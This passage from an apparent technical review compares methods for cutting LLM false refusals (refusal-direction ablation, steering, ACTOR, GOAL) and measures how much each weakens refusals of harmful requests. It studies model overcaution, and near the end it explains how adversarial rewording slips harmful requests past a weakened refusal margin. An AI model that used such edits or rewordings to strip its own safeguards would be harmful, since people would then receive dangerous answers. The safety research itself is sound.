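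The two vectors now had opposite effects. Adding the harmfulness vector to harmless requests began to switch Qwen2-7B's reply from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal vector generally kept the reply at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness vector made the model reply "No", but subtracting the refusal vector did not. The refusal vector therefore seems to push the model towards words of refusal without changing how it classifies the request. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was only about 0.1.

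The models' activations already distinguish many falsely refused requests from harmful ones, which is encouraging for any remedy for false refusals. A classifier using only the harmfulness score correctly labelled 100% of the falsely refused XSTest prompts as harmless for Llama-2-7B, 91.6% for Qwen2-7B and 78.5% for Llama-3-8B.

But separating harmfulness from refusal is different from separating false refusals from safety refusals. Wang and colleagues build both of their vectors from template tokens that follow the request. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last of those tokens, falsely refused requests resembled refused harmful ones. This resemblance may help explain why ablating the raw false-refusal vector did so much damage. The two kinds of request differ most clearly at a position that Wang and colleagues do not use to build their vectors.

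Recognising a request as harmful also doesn't guarantee a refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. An edited model could likewise distinguish harmful requests perfectly and still answer them, so measuring these scores can't replace testing the model's responses.

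### False refusals that differ by task

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal directly in Llama-3.1-8B. The study placed harmless, sensitive and harmful text inside five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decoding ciphers and answering questions from a supplied document. Refusing to translate a sentence or judge its sentiment counted as a false refusal even if the sentence was harmful. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes refusing to translate a question that the model would rightly refuse to answer.

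The false-refusal direction and the general refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 at layer 17. The formula from the earlier two-dimensional example, 1 − c², gives the share of the refusal component that survives ablation of the raw vector, which is about 83% here. Maskey and colleagues also measured the cosine on a larger set of twelve tasks and found more overlap.

| Model and tasks | Cosine | Refusal component left by ablating the raw vector |
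|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five tasks | 0.41 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, twelve tasks | 0.67 | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B, twelve tasks | 0.90 | 19% |

The figure of 0.41 therefore makes the two kinds of refusal look more separate than they are in other conditions. The last column is calculated for a single layer and is not a measured refusal rate, but it shows how much more orthogonalization has to remove in some models than in others.

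Maskey and colleagues also found that false refusals varied by task. In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task, and falsely refused requests lay close to answered requests for the same task. When they built a separate direction for each task in Llama, one shared direction captured 79.7% of the safety-refusal directions but only 46.9% of the false-refusal directions. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (78.9% against 74.6%) and Gemma-3-4B (73.5% against 67.3%), so the finding that false refusals lack a common direction is well supported only for Llama.

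Where it does hold, it limits what a single vector can achieve. Averaging over many kinds of false refusal tends to cancel what is specific to each kind, and orthogonalization may then subtract much of what they share. This could be one reason Wang and colleagues' edit left many false refusals in place. After the edit, for example, Llama-2-13B answered only 26.7% of the OR-Bench-Hard test requests, up from 5.5%.

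Maskey and colleagues next compared ablating the general refusal vector with a task-specific method that steers activations only within the region associated with a known harmless task.

| Edit | False refusals | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| General refusal vector ablated | 25% | 20% |
| Task-specific method | 0% | 30% |

Ablating the general vector removed more safety refusals than false ones, which is expected because the vector was built on harmful requests. The task-specific result is more worrying because that method was designed around the difference between the two kinds of refusal, yet it still removed more than half of the safety refusals.

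Neither edit tests Wang and colleagues' method, because neither ablates an orthogonalized false-refusal vector. The experiment is also small, with 48 false refusals, all from sentiment analysis and translation, and 75 safety refusals in the five-task dataset. The researchers ran each evaluation only once. Even with 75 independent harmful requests for each edit, the task-specific method's ten-point advantage on safety refusals would have a 95% interval from about −4 to +24 points. But the fall from 65% to 30% is too large for chance to explain at that sample size.

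A simple classifier could tell false refusals from safety refusals almost perfectly using activations from the first layer, but this is weak evidence that the two can be separated. Maskey and colleagues caution that the two groups of text came from different datasets, so the classifier may have detected differences in wording. Wang and colleagues' harmful and pseudo-harmful requests also come from different sources, so part of the angle between their two vectors may reflect how each dataset phrases its requests rather than how the model refuses them.

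Maskey and colleagues also looked for a single component responsible for false refusals. They replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, with its output on a request the model had answered. The most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 false refusals. This suggests that the decision depends on many components, which would make it harder to remove false refusals without weakening refusals of harmful requests.

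### Eleven refusal directions

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of questions that treat the model as a person. They built each direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 ordinary ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between directions for different kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions built from different samples of the same kind usually had cosines above 0.95, so sampling error can't explain the differences between kinds.

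Despite these angles, the directions had similar effects when the researchers added them to the model's activations. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the benign ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, one made the model stress that it had no body, while another made it express confusion.

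Some of this uniformity comes from steering the model so strongly that it refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, depending on the direction, Gemma refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful requests and between 38% and 82% of the benign ones. The trade-offs have similar shapes across directions, but the choice of direction still matters at moderate strengths.

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of features that are easier to interpret, to explain the similarity. At each of three layers, they listed the 1,000 features most strongly associated with each of 11 kinds of refusal. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. Different kinds of refusal thus seem to share a core and differ mainly in more specialised features. If false refusals use the same core, an edit can remove them and leave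 safety refusals intact only by acting on the specialised features.

### What happened when they removed a direction

Joad and colleagues ablated each direction and counted how many previously refused harmful requests the model stopped refusing. Unlike adding a direction, which shows whether it can cause refusals, this shows whether existing refusals depend on it, which is what matters for a remedy that works by ablation.

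| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over-refusal" direction, from XSTest | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

An appendix gives different figures for the XSTest direction (91.8%, 39.8% and 1.3%), but the order of the models is the same. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that removing a raw false-refusal direction would eliminate most safety refusals in one model and hardly any in another, though there are two reasons for caution.

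The XSTest direction may not represent false refusals. The main text describes a contrast between safe prompts that sound dangerous and ordinary safe prompts, which would give a false-refusal vector. The appendix instead puts XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts on the refusal side and its 250 safe prompts on the other. That would give a vector for safety refusals, and ablating it should remove them. Until it is clear which contrast was used, the 73.5% is weak evidence about the damage done by ablating false-refusal vectors.

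The percentages also depend on how the researchers selected the requests. They counted only harmful requests that the model had refused before the edit. These could change from refused to answered but not the other way, so every unstable label counts as damage. Joad and colleagues themselves note that this selection makes some loss of refusals expected. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same fine-tuned Gemma model. Noise of that size could explain Gemma's 4.0% but not Qwen's 73.5%.

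These figures also aren't compliance rates, because the selection leaves out harmful requests that the model already answered. In the original experiment, ablating the raw false-refusal vector made Llama-2-7B answer about 45% of the 125 harmful requests it had refused, counted in roughly the same way. In the four-pool test, the model had already answered half of the harmful requests and refused half of the benign ones, so difficult cases are far more common than in ordinary traffic. The test is therefore sensitive to changes at the boundary between refusing and answering, but its rates don't predict how often users would see those changes.

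Another comparison in the same paper is closer to what Wang and colleagues did, and it favours separability. Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation on answered benign requests from the average on refused benign requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the resulting vector had an average cosine of only about 0.10 with the general refusal vector. Correcting for estimation noise, which lowers the cosine, raises it only to about 0.12 (0.10 / √(0.77 × 0.92), where 0.77 and 0.92 are the cosines between repeated estimates of the new vector and of the refusal vector, respectively). The cosine was higher, at 0.39, when they used a refusal vector built from XSTest.

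The directions for the two kinds of refusal may therefore be nearly at right angles in Gemma-2-9B, while in Gemma-3-4B, where their cosine is 0.90, they are hardly separate. The teams used different models, requests and definitions of a false refusal, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The choice of pseudo-harmful requests used to build the vector does matter. Wang and colleagues chose OR-Bench-Hard partly because, in preliminary experiments, orthogonalized vectors from this difficult dataset disturbed safety refusals least. A vector built from other requests may disturb them more.

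### From a right angle to an intact refusal

Full orthogonalization leaves an activation's refusal component unchanged, but only at one layer and along one average direction, and a safety refusal depends on more than that component.

Wang and colleagues orthogonalize each candidate vector against the refusal vector from the same layer and token position, but ablate the chosen vector everywhere. In Llama-3-8B, the most effective refusal vectors were at layer 13, while the most effective false-refusal vectors were mostly at layer 24 once λ reached 0.6. Wang and colleagues think this distance protects safety refusals. But the edit also removes the chosen vector at layer 13, where it could still overlap with the refusal vector.

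A small overlap between the chosen vector and the refusal vector would do little direct damage. If their cosine were 0.3 at layer 13, ablation would leave 91% of the refusal component there. That is probably enough for the model to refuse a blatant request, but perhaps not one that it only just refuses before ablation. Computing the cosine at every layer would reveal any overlap and take very little work.

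Perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other in later layers, so *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* proposes a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it only if ablating either one leaves the other's influence unchanged through the layers. The paper reports refusal directions that meet this standard, but finding them required a search specifically for independence.

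Their search starts with a random direction and adjusts it repeatedly so that adding it causes refusals, ablating it removes them, and ablation changes answers to harmless requests as little as possible. On XSTest, directions found this way gave a better trade-off between harmful and safe requests than directions from subtracting averages. Someone could adapt the search to false refusals by penalising any change in the model's responses to harmful requests. The resulting vector would then depend on the model's behaviour after the edit as well as the angle before it.

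### When refusal has several directions

The same paper found that refusal can involve a whole family of directions. It describes them as a cone, with up to five dimensions. If b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions, the cone contains every combination

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

in which no weight a is negative and at least one is positive. Moving an activation along any direction in the cone makes the model more likely to refuse. Orthogonalization against a single average protects only one of these directions.

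A two-dimensional example shows how badly this could go wrong. Suppose that the model refuses whenever either of two coordinates exceeds 2.5, and that the averages are:

- harmless requests at (0, 0)
- requests for help with fraud at (4, 0)
- requests for help with violence at (0, 4)
- pseudo-harmful requests at (3, 1)

With equal numbers of fraud and violence requests, the harmful average is (2, 2), which is also the refusal vector. The raw false-refusal vector is (3, 1). Its component along the refusal vector is (2, 2). Full orthogonalization subtracts this component and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to the refusal vector.

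Ablating (1, −1) makes each request's two coordinates equal. The fraud requests at (4, 0), the violence requests at (0, 4) and the pseudo-harmful requests at (3, 1) all move to (2, 2). Neither coordinate now exceeds 2.5, so the model answers all of them. Yet each request keeps its entire component along the refusal vector, and the average activation for harmful requests doesn't change, so checking that average wouldn't reveal that the model had stopped refusing them.

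The example is deliberately extreme, and real safety refusals appear to be more alike. In Joad and colleagues' measurements on Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for hate speech, help with crime and inappropriate topics had pairwise cosines between 0.81 and 0.92. Zhao and colleagues also found similar refusal directions across risk categories, and refusal of harmful requests did not collapse in any of Wang and colleagues' five models. A partial version of the problem remains plausible, particularly for kinds of harm that were rare among the requests used to build the refusal vector. Ablation would then mainly weaken refusals of those kinds of harm, and the overall refusal rate might barely change.

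One possible fix is to orthogonalize the false-refusal vector against several refusal directions, perhaps one for each type of harm. This would protect more refusals of harmful requests but leave less of the vector to ablate, so the model would probably keep more false refusals.

### How training changes the directions

The refusal direction depends on how a model learned to refuse, so the angle between the two kinds of refusal can vary between models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* started with three models without chat training and trained each to refuse using three methods. One version learned from example replies, another from replies preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and a third from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction different from the original model's and from those of the other two methods.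 The direction in the version trained on reasoning differed most from the other two.

The researchers aimed to change only the training method, but the third version was trained on 11,179 prompts and the others on 20,000, so some of the difference may come from the data. Even so, the result suggests that a false-refusal vector is specific to one trained version of a model. A developer who retrains the model needs to build a new vector and repeat the harmful-request tests.

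The versions also differed in how well they distinguished safe requests from harmful ones. The Gemma-2-9B version trained on reasoning refused 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and gave harmful answers to 7.9% of the prompts in a StrongREJECT test that included several disguised forms of each request. The version trained on example replies did worse on both, at 36.0% and 31.0%. A model can therefore avoid nearly all false refusals on a test set while keeping most safety refusals. Training on reasoning worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B, which still refused 42.8% of the safe prompts.

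Training also affected how the models responded to steering. In the Gemma version trained on preferred and rejected replies, steering away from refusal lowered the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 31.2% to 20.4%, and harmful answers rose only marginally. Steering damaged Llama-3.1-8B far more. Steering towards refusal reduced one version's accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions from 35.5% to zero, while Gemma's stayed roughly stable. Refusal and general knowledge seem to overlap more in Llama, so a steering strength that is safe for one model may severely impair another.

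Reasoning-based training could be a particular problem for a method that takes its vector from a single layer. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after the other two kinds of training, but after reasoning-based training it grew gradually through the network, so there may be no single layer whose vector represents refusal well. The five models that Wang and colleagues edited don't write out reasoning before they answer, so their results are weak evidence about models that do.

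Even models from one family can differ in how well the two kinds of refusal separate. As Wang and colleagues lowered λ, Llama-2-7B answered more and more harmful requests, while Llama-2-13B continued to refuse most of them and answered many more pseudo-harmful ones. The two kinds of refusal were apparently well separated in the 13B model before any orthogonalization. Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training made this model refuse so readily that weakening refusal affects pseudo-harmful requests first. That explanation is uncertain, because the unedited 70B model refused slightly more of the OR-Bench-Hard requests than the 13B model did. Researchers could test it by giving one model lighter and heavier safety training and measuring the angle between the two vectors each time.

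## What other teams found when they compared methods

Tests by teams that did not design the method are especially useful because the two kinds of refusal overlap more in some models than in others. Three teams have compared ablation with other remedies. They call it "Surgical", after the title of the original paper. The most informative comparison tested three models with 516 harmful requests each. Ablation clearly increased harmful answers in two of the models, by two to four percentage points.

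### The original comparison

Wang and colleagues compared ablation with four other methods on Llama-2-7B, using both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. SCANS, which Cao, Yang and Zhao introduced in 2024, classifies each request and steers the model towards or away from refusal. Self-CD runs the model with and without a safety prompt and contrasts the two sets of token probabilities. SafeDecoding adjusts the probabilities using a second model trained for safety. DRO optimises a safety prompt added to each request.

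| Method | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 85.2% | 0% |
| Self-CD | 85.2% | 2.5% |
| SafeDecoding | 75.2% | 0.5% |
| DRO | 58.5% | 1.5% |
| SCANS | 91.8% | 6.5% |

SCANS answered more safe prompts than ablation, but it also answered 13 of the 200 unsafe ones, too many to be due to chance. The difference between ablation and Self-CD is less certain. If the two were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as five unsafe answers to none would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

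Wang and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other methods' figures from the SCANS paper. At least two of the copied figures can't be simple shares of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. One is 91.8%, but 229 prompts would be 91.6% and 230 would be 92.0%. The SCANS team probably counted or averaged its results differently, so a gap of a few points between the two papers may mean little.

Copying also distorted the comparison of general ability. Wang and colleagues listed an MMLU score of 40.5 for SCANS and 47.2 for ablation, and concluded that SCANS sacrifices general ability. Chen, Hao and colleagues later tested both methods in the same set-up in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026). SCANS scored 46.8, the same as the unedited model, and ablation scored 46.5. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from differences in testing.

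The original comparison also lacks a row for the unedited model. In two later studies, unedited Llama-2-7B answered 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, so ablation may have raised the rate by only about five points, to 85.2%. The gain is much larger on harder sets such as OR-Bench-Hard.

### Re-runs of the original method

Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, ran the official ablation code on two models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama-2-7B's average compliance rate on five sets of pseudo-harmful requests rose from 61.5% to 86.4%. Its safety score on AdvBench hardly changed, going from the equivalent of two harmful answers out of 520 to three.

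Gemma-7B's compliance with pseudo-harmful requests rose much less, by 3.9 points, and its compliance with harmful requests rose more, by 3.0 points, from 6.0% to 9.0%. The approximate 95% interval for the increase in harmful compliance is −0.2 to +6.2 points, if the two runs are treated as independent.

Chen and colleagues tested three models with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Their main safety test combines four sets of harmful requests that cover hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

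| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Rise in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 of 516 | 12 of 516 | 2.1 | +0.8 to +3.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 13 of 516 | 31 of 516 | 3.5 | +1.0 to +5.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 of 516 | 3 of 516 | 0.4 | −0.4 to +1.1 |

For Llama-2-7B, the totals are enough to apply McNemar's test without the results for individual requests, because the unedited model gave only one harmful answer and so at most one request can have changed from a harmful answer to a refusal. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur less than 0.4% of the time. For Gemma-7B, the probability would be about 1% even if all 13 of the original harmful answers had changed to refusals.

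With a margin of two points, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B fail the non-inferiority test and Llama-2-13B passes. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that, when they lowered λ, the two kinds of refusal seemed best separated in the 13B model. On JailbreakBench, Chen and colleagues found a rise of one point in each Llama model and three points in Gemma-7B. Those rises would have been inconclusive on their own because the test used only 100 requests.

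The result is an imperfect replication because the value of λ is uncertain. Chen and colleagues used the default settings that the method's designers recommend. They may have used full orthogonalization, as in the original main results, or a λ of about 0.8, which Wang and colleagues recommend for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. If they used 0.8, the weaker orthogonalization may have caused some of the damage.

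The type of request may also matter. Wang and colleagues built their refusal vector partly from AdvBench. After the edit, Llama-2-7B gave one more harmful answer on AdvBench and 11 more on Chen and colleagues' requests. Orthogonalization may preserve refusals of requests like those used to build the vector better than refusals of hate speech or controversial claims. But the two teams used different judges, and Gemma-7B became less safe on both sets, so this explanation needs a direct test.

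Dabas and colleagues found that the benefits of ablation also depend heavily on the pseudo-harmful requests used to build the vector. When they took these from OKTest instead of OR-Bench, average compliance on pseudo-harmful requests fell from 86.4% to 63.9%, barely above the unedited model's 61.5%. A developer who builds a vector from different data therefore can't assume that it will reduce false refusals as much as the published one did, or that it will leave refusals of harmful requests intact.

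### A re-run with a different version of the method

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, tested a modified ablation on three newer models. Besides ablating a false-refusal vector, this version adds the general refusal vector to the activations, which makes refusals more likely. They used Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, to judge responses to harmful requests. The first column of figures is the average over five sets of pseudo-harmful requests.

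| Model | Pseudo-harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% → 71% | 28% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 89% | 5% → 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% → 77% | 7% → 9% |

The modified method helped Qwen2.5-7B considerably. It made Qwen2.5-1.5B more cautious with both kinds of request, and it made Llama-3-8B slightly worse on both.

These results are weak evidence about the original method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tuned the strengths of addition and ablation separately for each model. The addition strength was 0.5 for Llama-3-8B and 0.1 for the two Qwen models, which may explain why Llama-3-8B refused more safe requests. The ablation strengths ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each strength is the share of the false-refusal component that the edit removes, the edit left at least half of that component in every model, whereas ordinary ablation removes all of it.

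Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used different starting models. They gave each of the developers' released chat models the same additional safety training so that every method would start from the same point. This makes the comparison fairer, but the models may have learned to refuse differently from the ones people use.

### How the alternatives try to protect safety refusals

The main alternatives to ablation either treat harmful and safe requests differently or train the model to separate them.

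**SCANS** checks whether each request looks harmful before it steers the model. It adds a refusal vector to the activations if the request looks harmful and subtracts the vector if it looks safe. This strengthens refusals of harmful requests that the check classifies correctly, but it steers the model towards answering those that the check mistakes for safe. The check also adds computation to every request.

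In Chen and colleagues' tests, SCANS raised the number of harmful answers from 1 to 19 out of 516 in Llama-2-7B and from 13 to 20 in Gemma-7B, but the number stayed at 1 in Llama-2-13B. SCANS also reduced the share of XSTest's safe prompts that Gemma-7B answered from 70% to 56%.

**ACTOR**, the method that Dabas and colleagues propose, changes the weights of a single layer through training. It uses harmful, pseudo-harmful and harmless requests, and sets a target activation for each one. If a is the current activation and r is the refusal vector scaled to length one, the targets are

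safe or pseudo-harmful request: a − α r(r·a)

harmful request: a + α r(r·a)

With α = 1, the upper formula would be ordinary ablation of the refusal vector, but ACTOR uses much smaller values and repeats the adjustment during training. The size of each shift depends on the request's existing component along the refusal direction. With α = 0.2, for example, a pseudo-harmful request with a component of 3 would get a target of 2.4, and a harmful request with a component of 4 would get a target of 4.8, increasing the gap between them from 1 to 2.4.

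Dabas and colleagues chose this rule after measuring the smallest shift that made Llama-2-7B answer each falsely refused request. Requests with larger refusal components generally needed larger shifts, but the correlation was only 0.63, so the component accounts for about 40% of the variation in shift size. Training with one fixed shift for all requests worked much worse and made the model write nonsense.

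On Llama-2-7B, ACTOR raised average compliance with pseudo-harmful requests from 61.5% to 90.7%, while the number of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests that the model answered rose from two to five. On Gemma-7B, ACTOR raised compliance with pseudo-harmful requests by 5.3 points and with harmful requests by 1.5 points. Ablation did worse on both measures on Gemma-7B.

**GOAL**, from Chen and colleagues, applies orthogonalization to training updates instead of activations. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would make the desired reply more probable. Gradients from harmful requests paired with refusals point mostly in a few shared directions. Chen and colleagues find the ten main ones and remove them from the gradient g of each pseudo-harmful example:

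g′ = g − Pg

Here Pg is the part of g that lies along those ten directions. GOAL does not change gradients from harmful and harmless examples. Learning to answer a pseudo-harmful request should then leave the weights unchanged along the directions most closely tied to refusing harmful requests. GOAL also trains the model to keep its activations for harmful and pseudo-harmful requests apart.

The protection is approximate, for much the same reason that later layers don't preserve right angles between activations. The training software rescales each number in the gradient before changing the weights, which brings back a small component along the ten directions. Chen and colleagues measured this component at about 4% of the length of the rescaled gradient.

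GOAL raised average compliance on five pseudo-harmful sets from 62% to 91% in Llama-2-7B, while harmful answers rose from 1 to 7 of 516. In Gemma-7B, compliance rose from 72% to 86% and harmful answers fell from 13 to 6. The evidence that orthogonalization protected safety is less clear. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with orthogonalization alone, it gave 10 harmful answers, compared with 11 after ordinary training on the same data. The corresponding counts were 8 and 12 for Gemma-7B, and 6 and 1 for Llama-2-13B.

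**Semantic Routing Calibration**, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, targets attention heads that cause false refusals. The researchers found these heads by comparing pairs of requests with the same verb but different nouns, such as killing a process and killing a person. When the model's first token suggests a refusal, the method weakens or reverses the output of those heads. It then combines the edited model's predictions with those of the unedited model under a strict safety prompt.

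Much of the protection comes from the safety prompt. Llama-3-8B refused 90% of harmful requests with the prompt and 82% without it. In one example, the model had rejected a hateful claim about a religion but repeated it when the heads alone were adjusted. Adding the unedited model's predictions restored the rejection.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) intervene earlier, while a developer is training a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). They point to an existing defence that cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B to 5.5% but made the model refuse 76% of a set of benign prompts. Their method weights each harmful training example by how closely its activations resemble those of falsely refused requests. It also teaches the model to refuse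 after a harmful opening, so that refusal depends on more context than the request alone. They report a better balance between resisting attacks and answering benign prompts than existing defences, but their method adds safety training, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of an edit that removes refusals.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) targeted refusals on political topics in an 80-billion-parameter model and checked safety on JailbreakBench. That benchmark has 100 requests, so it could easily miss a rise like those Chen and colleagues found.

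### The results side by side

The table shows changes in percentage points from each study's own starting model. "Safe" is the average change in compliance on five sets of pseudo-harmful requests, so a higher number means fewer false refusals. "Harmful" is the change in compliance with harmful requests, where lower is better.

| Method | Model | Safe | Harmful | Judge of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
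| Ablation | Llama-2-7B | +24.9 | +0.2 | GPT-4o |
| Ablation | Gemma-7B | +3.9 | +3.0 | GPT-4o |
| Ablation | Llama-2-7B | +22.1 | +2.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Ablation | Llama-2-13B | +19.0 | +0.4 | GPT-5.1 |
| Ablation | Gemma-7B | +5.8 | +3.5 | GPT-5.1 |
| SCANS | Llama-2-7B | +20.2 | +3.5 | GPT-5.1 |
| SCANS | Llama-2-13B | +17.7 | 0.0 | GPT-5.1 |
| SCANS | Gemma-7B | −2.1 | +1.4 | GPT-5.1 |
| ACTOR | Llama-2-7B | +26.5 | +2.1 | GPT-5.1 |
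| ACTOR | Llama-2-13B | +23.5 | +0.2 | GPT-5.1 |
| ACTOR | Gemma-7B | +8.2 | +1.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| GOAL | Llama-2-7B | +29.0 | +1.2 | GPT-5.1 |
| GOAL | Llama-2-13B | +29.6 | 0.0 | GPT-5.1 |
| GOAL | Gemma-7B | +14.0 | −1.4 | GPT-5.1 |
| Ablation plus addition | Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.2 | −6 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Ablation plus addition | Qwen2.5-7B | +18.2 | +2 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Ablation plus addition | Llama-3-8B | −3.4 | +2 | Llama Guard 3 |
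| Routing Calibration | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +11.6 | −5 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Routing Calibration | Qwen2.5-7B | +21.6 | +3 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Routing Calibration | Llama-3-8B | +14.2 | +3 | Llama Guard 3 |

The teams also used different requests, so only rows with the same model and judge are comparable. In the rows judged by GPT-5.1, GOAL beats ablation on both measures in all three models. ACTOR beats ablation on both measures in two models, and in Llama-2-7B ACTOR answers more safe requests and the same number of harmful ones. The ACTOR result is more persuasive than the GOAL result because it comes from Chen and colleagues, who designed a competing method.

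However, GOAL and ACTOR had an advantage in their training data. Both used pseudo-harmful requests from three of the five benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used for testing, although the test requests were new. Ablation's designers built their vector from only one of these benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard. Ordinary training on GOAL's 500 examples, without GOAL's special steps, gained 23.5 points on Llama-2-7B. The trained methods still beat ablation on the two benchmarks that supplied no training data, so the overlap in benchmarks doesn't explain their whole lead.

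On Llama-2-7B, ablation averaged about two points higher than SCANS across the five benchmarks, but its lead came entirely from OR-Bench-Hard, where it scored 68% and SCANS 41%. On the other four, SCANS averaged 93% and ablation 88%.

### Why one result per method can mislead

Each row in the table shows a method at one strength, but most of these methods can be adjusted to reduce false refusals at the risk of more harmful answers. Llama-2-7B, for example, answered 65.6% of hard pseudo-harmful requests and 3.1% of harmful ones after ablation with λ = 1, but 100% and 46.1% with λ = 0. Suppose a rival method led the model to answer 80% of the pseudo-harmful requests and 10% of the harmful ones. The rival would be more helpful but less safe than ablation at λ = 1, and the reverse would be true at λ = 0, so neither comparison would show which method is better.

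Researchers can compare methods using a trade-off curve. They run each method at several strengths, plot false refusals against harmful answers, and compare the methods at strengths where they give the same number of harmful answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide data for comparing two groups of attention heads this way. They multiplied the heads' outputs by a negative number, and a larger magnitude made the edit stronger. Before the edit, the model refused 52% of safe requests and 99% of harmful ones.

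| Heads | Multiplier | False refusals | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 highest-ranked | −0.2 | 13% | 88% |
| 64 highest-ranked | −0.5 | 11% | 85% |
| 64 highest-ranked | −0.6 | 10% | 75% |
| Next 64 | −0.5 | 34% | 96% |
| Next 64 | −1.3 | 27% | 87% |
| Next 64 | −2.0 | 25% | 57% |

At a multiplier of −0.5, editing the highest-ranked heads leaves fewer false refusals than editing the next group, but also fewer refusals of harmful requests, so it isn't clear from this comparison which group is the better target. The highest-ranked heads are better when the two groups are compared at similar safety. When the model refuses 87 or 88% of harmful requests, the false refusal rate is 13% after editing the highest-ranked heads and 27% after editing the next group.

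The curve also shows that harmful compliance rose from 1% to 12% even at the mildest setting for the highest-ranked heads, which readers can miss if they only compare heads with each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as preserving a high level of safety, but an 11-point rise would exceed every margin considered so far.

Curves also reduce the advantage that researchers give their own method by tuning it. Dabas and colleagues tried several values of α for ACTOR and reported the best results, while Chen and colleagues ran ablation and SCANS at their default settings. Tuning usually requires a rule for weighing the two kinds of error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose their settings on 90 requests, giving equal weight to answering safe requests and refusing harmful ones. Under that rule, a setting that raises harmful compliance by one point is still better if it lowers false refusals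 by more than one point. A developer who cares more about preventing harmful answers would choose a milder setting, and the methods might rank differently there.

Wang and colleagues plotted ablation's results over a range of λ but compared it with SCANS at only one setting. For a fair comparison, someone could lower λ until ablation answers as many safe XSTest prompts as SCANS, then count the unsafe prompts that each answers. Both methods would need to start from the same model and be scored by the same judge. Training methods need a new run for each strength, but this is practical for ACTOR, which took four minutes to train Llama-2-7B on one high-end graphics processor.

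The curve is most useful where harmful compliance stays within a margin chosen in advance. Because the curves for different methods can cross, the method that does best when the model answers 25% of harmful requests may do worst when it answers 2%. Even Chen and colleagues' 516 requests would be too few to reliably distinguish methods that differ by one percentage point in that lower range.

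## Whether safety refusals hold under pressure, in other languages and in agents

The comparisons between methods mostly used plain harmful requests in English, sent to a chat model. Someone who wants a harmful answer may disguise the request, write it in another language or send it to a model that can act through software tools. An edit can weaken a refusal without reversing it, so a model that still refuses plain harmful requests may refuse less reliably in these settings.

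### How a safety margin can shrink unnoticed

Adversarial rewording rephrases a harmful request without changing its aim to get past a model's safety training. Some tests use a fixed set of rewordings. In others, called adaptive tests, a program keeps revising each request in response to the model's answers.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model refuses whenever a request's refusal component exceeds 2.5. A plain harmful request has a component of 4. Ablation with λ = 0.8 leaves about 92% of that, or 3.67, so the model still refuses. If rewording the request lowers its component to 2.7, the unedited model narrowly refuses, but ablation reduces the component to 2.48 and the model answers.

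The edit reverses more refusals when the requests start closer to the threshold. The table is based on the assumptions that refusal components follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 and that ablation again leaves 92% of each component.

| Harmful requests | Average component before the edit | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Moderately reworded | 3.0 | 20% | 32% |
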